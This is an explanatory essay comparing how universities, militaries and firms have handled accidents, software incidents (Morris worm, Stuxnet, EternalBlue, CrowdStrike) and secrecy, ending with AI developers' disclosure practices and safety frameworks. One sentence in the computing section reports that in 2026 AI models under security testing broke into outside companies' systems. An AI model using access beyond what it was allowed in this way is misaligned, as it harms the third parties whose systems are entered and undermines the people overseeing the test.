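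In 2016, a tank of hydrogen and oxygen exploded at the University of Hawaii, and a postdoctoral researcher lost part of her arm. The laboratory had not grounded the tank against static electricity, and a state agency had noted earlier safety problems that remained unresolved. One explosion doesn't prove that laboratories in general failed to improve, but there is too little data up to 2026 to show how much safer academic laboratories have become.

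### What universities do better

Professors' independence can also make a laboratory safer. After the Texas Tech explosion, a review board for the research program recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, but the university's professors chose 50. Tenure makes it easier for professors to object to dangerous work, though it doesn't protect students who object. When the American Association for the Advancement of Science made Harran a fellow, protests from other chemists led it to withdraw the honor.

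Some universities publish reports on their own accidents. The University of Texas posts reports of fires, explosions and chemical exposures online. The University of Hawaii hired UCLA's safety center to investigate its explosion, and the full report is public, as UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)* describes. At public universities, records requests, student newspapers and campaigners can also expose what administrators would prefer to hide.

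The greatest safety advantage of university laboratories is that they usually work with small amounts of material. The Bhopal plant released about four million times as much material by weight as the Texas Tech students had made. According to Undark, the worst academic laboratory disaster may have been a 2007 explosion in Argentina that killed six people. But small amounts offer less protection against anything that can copy itself, such as smallpox or the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released onto the internet in 1988.

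## Incidents in computing

Software can copy itself perfectly with few resources and reach another continent in under a second, whereas chemicals thin out as they drift. A single student's program can therefore cause as much trouble as a large company's. Computing is also the closest precedent for AI, and in 2026 AI models undergoing security tests broke into outside companies' systems. The best-known computing incidents include deliberate releases, thefts and an accident, so they are relevant to both safety and security.

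### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which linked about 60,000 computers at the time. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. Morris's worm got in through flaws in common software, weak passwords and links between computers that trusted each other. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He launched the worm from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from.

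Morris meant the worm to go unnoticed, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy. He worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he programmed it to ignore that answer one time in seven, which was far too often. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist who helped fight the worm, describes a machine at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 attempted infections in one night (*The Internet Worm Incident*, 1991). If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 copies would have ignored the check and kept running. Across the country, overloaded computers slowed to a halt or crashed.

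The worm had no off switch. When Morris saw what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 a.m. anonymously posted instructions for stopping it. The network was so clogged that the message took more than a day to get through. Many administrators disconnected their machines, which also cut them off from advice. At Purdue, computers with the first patch were reinfected. Experts at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch was not enough but had not announced this.

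University staff cleared the worm from most computers within two or three days. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that government agencies and companies were slower to respond.

Nobody knows how much damage the Morris worm did. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers, but GAO (1989) found that this number apparently came from an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected, which someone applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000 computers and the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. A computer security trade association put the cost at $96 million, which is $16,000 per computer even if 6,000 were infected. The worm destroyed no files, so the cost was mostly staff time.

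Cornell's inquiry called the $96 million figure "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving," according to the university newspaper's summary, which Comer (1989) reposted in *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. The inquiry accused Morris of "reckless disregard" for the likely consequences, but did not blame him for failing to report the flaws he had found. Universities and software companies disagreed about whether to report flaws at all, and nobody had given him clear rules. Cornell suspended him for at least a year. A court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

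No one at Cornell had known about the worm, and the university learned of Morris's involvement when the Washington Post called. Morris needed only a computer account, so a professor had less chance to intervene than with a chemistry student, who needs a laboratory and someone to buy the chemicals.

Later that month, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. It had a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. It could give advice but had no authority over anyone.

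### Deceiving the Linux maintainers

Linux is a free operating system that runs much of the internet, and anyone can propose a change to it, called a patch, for its maintainers to review. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Professor Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would notice patches that fixed a small problem but introduced a security flaw. They used false names and did not ask the maintainers for consent.

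The security conference that had accepted the researchers' paper later examined the five patches sent from their anonymous addresses. IEEE S&P (2021) reports that three contained flaws and that the maintainers rejected all three, though not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws. The fourth was a valid fix, and the fifth was unrelated to the experiment. The conference committee concluded that the results did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

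The researchers consulted the university's ethics board only after the conference had accepted the paper and people had objected online. The board decided that the study was not research on human subjects and so fell outside its authority. Accounts of the incident often say, wrongly, that the board approved the experiment. The conference committee later found that the researchers had given the board too little detail. One of the committee's own reviewers had briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody pursued it.

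In April 2021, the same research group sent Linux some poor-quality patches from an unrelated project, and the maintainers banned the whole university. The department head and other leaders learned the details of the experiment only on the day of the ban, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), although objections had begun the previous November. The leaders suspended the research, and Wu and Lu withdrew the paper. The maintainers overreacted too. The Linux developer Pavel Machek (2021) pointed out that they were still accusing the university of "bad faith" in late April, when the only deception had been in 2020.

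The lesson spread beyond the University of Minnesota because researchers everywhere want to publish at the same few conferences. One of these, IEEE S&P, set up an ethics committee that can reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university has approved the work.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of the worm.

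Stuxnet's designers took much more care than Morris. The worm did physical damage only if it detected the plant's particular equipment. It limited how many computers each infected USB stick could reach, and it was set to stop spreading in June 2012. It still escaped, and by late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 150 countries, around 60% of them in Iran. The oil company Chevron found it on its own network. There are no confirmed reports of physical damage outside Iran, so the limits on damage worked much better than the limits on spread.

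A small security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, about a year after the worm's earliest known attacks. Stuxnet relied on four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not known about. Microsoft had patched all four by the end of the year, but one patch was incomplete, and Microsoft had to issue another in 2015. Criminals had meanwhile begun using the same flaw.

### A stolen NSA exploit

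The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years and had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The NSA reportedly warned the company only after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
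| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announces that it has NSA hacking tools |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12, 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread |
| June 27, 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread |
| November 15, 2017 | The White House publishes its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose |

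WannaCry, which the US government blamed on North Korea, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. A British security researcher slowed the attack the same day by registering a web address that the program checked before locking any files.

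Russian military hackers planted NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. The White House's rough estimate of the worldwide damage was $10 billion.

The NSA was only partly to blame for the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, and many organizations had not installed it. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so it reached some patched machines. But if the agency had reported the Windows flaw years earlier, many more computers would have been safe by 2017.

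The US government decides whether to disclose software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a version of which has existed since about 2010. Under the 2017 rules, an agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from several departments. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for spying. The rules favor disclosure, and each year the board must reconsider any flaw it has kept secret. However, the NSA runs the board's secretariat, and agreements with foreign partners or contractors can restrict disclosure. In its first public figures, for 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws but did not say how many it kept secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the board would now disclose a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited.

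### Hacking Team and CrowdStrike

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments spyware for breaking into phones and computers. In July 2015, an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files and announced the theft from the company's Twitter account. The files included the spyware's code and invoices showing sales to Sudan's government, which the company had denied dealing with.

The leaked Hacking Team files also revealed flaws in Flash Player that Adobe had not known about. Criminals were using one within days, and Adobe released a patch for it on July 8, three days after the leak. Hacking Team had the same reason as the NSA to keep such flaws secret, since an exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw. Italy withdrew the company's general export license in 2016, but the business survived and later merged into another spyware firm.

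The American security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger disruption by accident. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, so a serious fault can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed more than 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

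CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a detection feature introduced that February. The feature was defined as having 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a specific value, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing input. The program that checked updates before release did not catch the problem because it was also written for 21 inputs.

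CrowdStrike had relied on a test from March and the success of four earlier updates. It released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own computers, but sent smaller updates like the faulty one to all customers at once to respond quickly to new attacks. This practice was meant to improve security, but it made an accident more dangerous. The company blamed a "confluence" of issues, which sounds like one of Perrow's normal accidents, but a staged release would probably have limited the damage to a few customers.

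CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online. CrowdStrike then added the missing tests, adopted staged releases, gave customers more control over updates and hired two outside firms to review its code.

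The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which replied that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million. Such a limit can weaken a rich firm's incentive to take care, much as a lack of assets does in Shavell's model.

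### Containment, disclosure and repair

| Case | Type | Reach | How outsiders found out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | University | 1,000 to 6,000 computers | Computers slowed down within hours | Mostly complete in two or three days |
| Linux experiment | University | No deliberate flaw accepted | A researcher publicized the paper about three months later | Maintainers rechecked the university's earlier patches |
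| Stuxnet | Military and intelligence | About 100,000 computers | A foreign security company found it | Microsoft issued patches over several months |
| EternalBlue | Military and intelligence | More than 200,000 computers in WannaCry alone | The Shadow Brokers published it | A patch came first, but many users had not installed it |
| Hacking Team | Firm | Unknown | The intruder published the files | Adobe patched the first flaw in three days |
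| CrowdStrike | Firm | More than 8.5 million computers | Computers crashed at once | About 99% back online in ten days |

Containment failed in every case except the Linux experiment, where it was done by the people being deceived. The number of affected computers is a poor measure of how careful an institution was, because it depended mostly on how many computers used the same software, and there were far fewer computers to infect in 1988.

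The incidents differ most clearly in disclosure, and the differences do not follow the type of institution. Morris and CrowdStrike caused obvious failures. The NSA and Hacking Team kept software flaws secret because disclosure would have made them less useful, and thieves then obtained them from both. CrowdStrike published its full analysis 18 days after the outage, much faster than any of the major university inquiries. But it had angry customers to reassure, so its speed is weak evidence of what a firm would do about a fault that only its own engineers had noticed.

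The institution responsible for an incident often left the repairs to others. Researchers at other universities stopped Morris's worm, and Microsoft and Adobe had to patch flaws that the NSA and Hacking Team had kept secret. Getting everyone to install a patch usually took much longer than writing it.

### A safety norm without inspectors

None of these six cases was subject to controls comparable to the registration, inspections and compulsory reporting required for select agents. Cornell and Minnesota needed no license to write harmful code. The NSA answered to its own inspector general and to congressional committees, but no outside agency inspected how it stored exploits. Italy's export license controlled whom Hacking Team could sell to, but not how securely it stored its files.

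CrowdStrike came closest to an outside inspection. It put each new version of Falcon through Microsoft's testing program for software that works deep inside Windows. The July update skipped this program because CrowdStrike classed such updates as data rather than code.

The field developed a norm called coordinated disclosure instead of inspections. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, which gets a limited time to fix it before the finder publishes the details. This limits both the risk that publishing a flaw will help attackers and the risk that keeping it secret will leave users unprotected. Both dangers were already clear in 1988. That October, Berkeley openly distributed a patch for a file-transfer program, which also showed attackers where to look, before other suppliers of the program had released patches. Over the next two months, intruders used the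 flaw to break into several sites, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was still waiting for a patch for some of its computers.

In the 1990s, independent researchers grew tired of companies that ignored their reports, and many began publishing security flaws immediately. Companies complained that this helped criminals. The two sides gradually settled on giving companies a deadline before publication, and CERT often acted as a go-between. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, chose 90 days in 2014. Many companies now also pay outsiders who report flaws. In 2019, Google said that software makers had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws its team reported. This rate is probably higher than usual, because a lone researcher has less influence than Google.

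Coordinated disclosure has some of the force that Responsible Care lacked, because it is backed by the threat of publication. But it applies only to flaws that someone chooses to report, and spy agencies and spyware companies benefit from keeping them secret. It would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because nobody outside the company had found the fault. Governments have begun to add legal duties. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report, from September 2026, flaws in their products that attackers are already using.

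## Secrecy and publication rules

Software researchers took about twenty years to agree on deadlines for disclosing flaws. Military programs, firms and universities have older and more formal rules about what to keep secret. These rules were written mostly with spies, business rivals or scientific credit in mind, but they also affect who hears about an accident.

### Atomic secrets

The strictest secrecy in American science began with university physicists. In early 1939, soon after German chemists discovered that neutrons could split uranium, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that a chain reaction could power a bomb and asked colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes his plan, in which authors would still send papers to journals to prove who came first, but the journals would delay printing them. Most of the British and American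 physicists Szilard approached agreed.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused in April 1939 to keep their results secret. They doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, and an American news release had wrongly suggested that others had already reported their latest result. They then published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom released, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

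Voluntary secrecy worked better in June 1940, as France was collapsing. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission, and a committee of physicists decided which to withhold. Enrico Fermi had already reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use graphite. German physicists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. This claim may be too strong, because in 1941 the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced the error to impurities, but the German army still judged pure graphite too expensive.

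Civilians also introduced compartments, which limit each person to the information they need for their task. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a government research council led by prominent scientists adopted the rule in 1940, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, enforced the rule more strictly and later said that scientists who knew about the whole project would "never do their own job."

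Dividing secret work into compartments can keep warnings from the people who need them. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned only through a chance visit by a Los Alamos scientist that their solutions could start a chain reaction. Quist reports that someone familiar with the plant gave a different account, in which the staff already knew of the danger and later measurements showed that their original equipment would have been safe.

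Congress made atomic secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data, covering nearly all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Restricted Data is "born classified," meaning that, unlike an ordinary military secret, it is classified without an official deciding to classify it. This applies even if a private citizen works it out without government help, so people could in theory lose the right to keep their own notes. A 1954 version of the act made it easier to release information to companies that wanted to build reactors.

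The government has rarely tested this power in court. In 1979, it obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

### Trade secrets and their limits

A company can keep a trade secret without an official's permission. Under US law, the information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trade secrets can include the results of failed experiments, so a rival may have to discover for itself that a method does not work.

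The law limits secrecy about hazards. American workplace rules let a chemical manufacturer withhold an ingredient's exact identity but not its known dangers, and the manufacturer must identify the ingredient to a doctor treating an emergency. Regulators often see more than the public does. For example, makers of aircraft software must document their work throughout the software's life so that aviation authorities can audit it (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

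Reporting rules are hard to enforce when only the company knows what it has found. American companies must tell the Environmental Protection Agency about evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle charges that it had withheld such evidence about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, in some cases for more than twenty years. The agency had learned of the problem from a lawyer who obtained the company's documents while representing a West Virginia farmer.

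Confidential settlements can hide hazards that lawsuits bring to light. Such a deal may suit both the company and the victim, who gets paid, but future customers don't learn of the danger. In September 2013, General Motors confidentially settled with the parents of a woman who had died in a car with a faulty ignition switch. The company began recalling cars with that switch five months later, and its compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the defect.

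### Open research at universities

University scientists earn credit by publishing first, so they usually want to disclose their results. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was exploiting this openness. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that the Soviets had acquired a lot of American technology, but little of it through universities and open publication.

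President Reagan largely accepted this view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to company research and industrial development. Under the directive, results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that wants to control them must classify them, and should consider whether to do so before it awards the grant.

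The directive makes an exception for restrictions that other laws impose. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, warned of a loophole that could let the administration reassert control. The policy has nevertheless lasted. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2008, and Stanford University's guidance *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated 2025) still relies on it.

NSDD-189 protects researchers' right to publish results but does not require them to publish accounts of accidents, and professors get little credit for doing so. It also treats research as either classified or open. This suits physics better than biology, where the same result may be dangerous in the wrong hands and useful to thousands of doctors.

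### The NSA and the cryptographers

The NSA had a near monopoly on advanced code-making in the United States until the 1970s. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Most internet security now depends on such methods. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified, although Diffie and Hellman had invented it without any secret information.

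In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography research could break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and told Hellman the university would defend him, but said "we can't go to jail for you." Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers that October. They let Hellman speak in their place because a tenured professor could more easily survive a long court case. The government took no action.

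In 1978, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. After protests, it withdrew the order within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but found no political support for one.

Inman settled for voluntary review. A study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer proposed that researchers send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could suggest changes, and authors could ignore them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared the system would become compulsory. The NSA objected to only two of the first 46 papers and resolved both cases with the authors. By 1989, it was approving about 93% of submissions, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, a news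 report from that year.

That report was about a paper Merkle had written at his new employer, Xerox. The company held the paper back after the NSA objected, but a programmer named John Gilmore distributed a copy online. This is only one case, but a large company may have more reason than a university to avoid annoying the government.

Accounts differ on what became of the voluntary review of cryptography papers. Inman recalled that it fell apart after about a decade because cryptography had gained so many uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says it was still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Both could be right if most researchers had stopped sending papers.

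Hellman was mostly right in hindsight. He had argued that businesses and private citizens would need strong encryption, and Inman now agrees. Inman also says that foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to American spying was smaller. Outsiders can't check this, because the record of what the NSA failed to decode is secret. Hellman later regretted listening to his ego instead of weighing both sides.

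Declassified documents have undercut what the NSA said about its secret role in an official encryption standard. In 1979, Inman called it "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. The documents show that the NSA had pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so a brute-force search was 256 times easier than with a 64-bit key. In 1998, a campaign group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

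Wallerstein cautioned against copying cryptography's voluntary review in other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to judge their work.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. That year, two teams with US government funding reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison put one H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus, and the hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands altered H5N1 itself and called the result "probably one of the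 most dangerous viruses you can make."

The teams sent their papers to *Nature* and *Science*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government but can't block publication, reviewed both papers. In late 2011, it unanimously recommended publishing the finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but without the details that someone would need to repeat the work. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that authorized researchers were to receive the full details.

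Nobody had a workable system for deciding who those researchers were and sending them the details. In January 2012, flu scientists agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board met again in March to consider revised papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reversal. Most members now thought the papers would not directly help anyone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. They also had new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in the wild. They worried that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding useful health information, and would cooperate less on flu.

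The six dissenters saw the same evidence but thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared as harmful as the original strain, so his paper would help an attacker immediately. They also doubted that existing surveillance was fast enough to make good use of the mutations, which might not be the ones that arise in nature. The US health secretary accepted the majority's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export license.

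It is still hard to say which side was right about publication. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers. But the dissenters feared a rare catastrophe, so years without one do not show that the risk was small. The benefits are also uncertain. Laboratories check new strains for these mutations, but nobody has shown that this has prevented an outbreak.

The clearest mistake was reviewing the work so late. The board itself said officials should catch such problems early in a project, before a manuscript is ready. A federal policy released that March would have caught these experiments when the researchers applied for funding, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

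### What secrecy delays and what it hides

Secrecy prevents misuse only until outsiders discover the same thing. British intelligence had developed the main ideas of public-key cryptography by about 1973, and American academics discovered them independently a few years later. The British work stayed secret until 1997. Secrecy is effective for longer when the work needs rare materials, as with the atomic bomb, or when outsiders have made a mistake that only the secret information would correct, as German physicists had with graphite.

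Secrecy is dangerous inside an institution because a program that hides its work loses the critics who could catch its mistakes. The Soviet navy's two nearly identical refueling accidents, twenty years apart, are an extreme example. American rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who decide what to classify may be the ones whom disclosure would embarrass.

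The table uses the accidents described earlier to compare how long the public had to wait.

| Type | Events that outsiders could easily notice | Facts that were easier to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Military program | SL-1 reactor: 1 day. Skull Valley nerve agent test: just over a week | Rocky Flats plutonium release: about 12 years. Sverdlovsk leak: 13 years until official admission. K-19 reactor: almost 30 years. Goldsboro bomb's last working switch: 52 years |
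| Firm | Bhopal: hours. Fukushima emergency: same day. CrowdStrike outage: at once | Fukushima meltdown: 2 months. Cause of the Lanzhou leak: 4 months. TEPCO's tsunami estimate: about 3 years |
| University | Chicago plague death: about a week. Texas Tech explosion: within 2 weeks | Texas A&M infections: about 14 months. UCLA's 2007 burns: more than 2 years |

The public heard about obvious accidents within days or weeks, whichever type of institution was responsible. Military programs kept less obvious facts hidden for much longer. One likely reason is that leaking a classified document can lead to prison, while breaking a confidentiality agreement usually leads to a lawsuit.

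This comparison is biased, because it includes only secrets that came out. Governments keep archives and eventually open some of them, so historians can find an accident fifty years later. Companies can often destroy old files, so their longest-kept secrets may never appear in such a table. DuPont's silence about PFOA shows that a firm can also hide a hazard for decades. The long military delays all date from the Cold War, and two of the four were Soviet. In 2015, the public learned of Dugway's live anthrax shipments within days of their discovery. The table is decent evidence that military secrecy can last for decades, but it only weakly supports the idea that firms and universities are more honest.

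### From open papers to system cards

AI developers at first published their work as academics do, but have moved toward trade secrecy. In February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a paper but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released four versions over nine months, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

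In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own model the same size as the largest version of GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released that version. They estimated that reproducing their model would cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution turned out to be unnecessary for GPT-2, but a nine-month delay was a small sacrifice to find that out.

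OpenAI later became much more secretive. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and since either could justify the omissions, outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months to protect its competitive position.

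AI firms also restricted what their staff could say. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and not to mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologized, said it had never taken back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. In July, Anthropic, a rival company, acknowledged that it had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements and said it would not enforce them.

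As of 2026, leading AI firms publish a good deal about their models' risks, but most keep their training data and methods secret for commercial reasons. With a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes tests for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. They also publish policies on which test results would require stronger safeguards. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the model, but often publish less about its dangers.

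This openness is more than chemical companies volunteered before Bhopal, but it has depended heavily on each firm's choices. In March 2025, Google released a test version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its safety document. The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Firms also choose which tests to run and how to describe them, and outsiders usually can't repeat the tests on the version the firm used.

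Kierans and colleagues argue that openness is in a careful firm's own interest, because good records can help show a court that it behaved reasonably. They cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was held liable for not having a working radio, even though most tugboats had none. By the same logic, one AI firm's published precautions could raise the legal standard for its rivals. However, a written warning can also help people suing the firm, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer that nobody write one. If documentation clearly saved money, it would also be harder to explain the opacity that Kierans and colleagues attribute to AI firms.

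Some laws now require AI developers to publish information about their models. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025 and require most developers to publish a summary of their training data. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers may still remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, so oversight by regulators and reports from employees are most important where information has been removed.

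AI companies also tend to publish information about a model when they release it as a product. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. A model that never goes on sale may never get a public system card, even if its developer uses it to write code and design the next model.

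## The safety record of frontier AI developers so far

Most of what is known about safety in frontier AI concerns firms, because they build almost all frontier models. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Armed forces mostly buy models from these firms, and university researchers mostly study models that someone else trained. Firms therefore disclose the most accidents partly because they have the most to disclose. The short public lists of accidents at militaries and universities are weak evidence that either is safer.

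### Promises to stop

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Twenty companies later promised to publish a framework, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

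A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with a basic science education to make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability. If a model comes close to having it, the company must protect the model better against theft and misuse, and must stop if it can't. Not every framework has all of these parts.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
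|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for changing the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

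All twelve companies reserved the right to change their frameworks, and several soon did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts."

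The firms argue that if the most careful company stops alone, customers and researchers may move to a less careful one. But that was equally true when the companies made the pledges, so they seem to have underestimated the risk rather than just discovered it. Their retreat fits the prediction that managers discount warnings when delay is expensive, although here they changed the rule before they had to break it.

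It is also unclear who at some firms could stop a release. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt one without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, the leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety, so that group has less formal power to stop a release than a sailor on an aircraft carrier has to stop a flight.

### Grading the companies

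The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, is a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development. For the July 2026 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the firms to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and protection against catastrophe. The final score is an average on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

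The table compares scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with the July 2026 scores reported in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MITSMR Middle East.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

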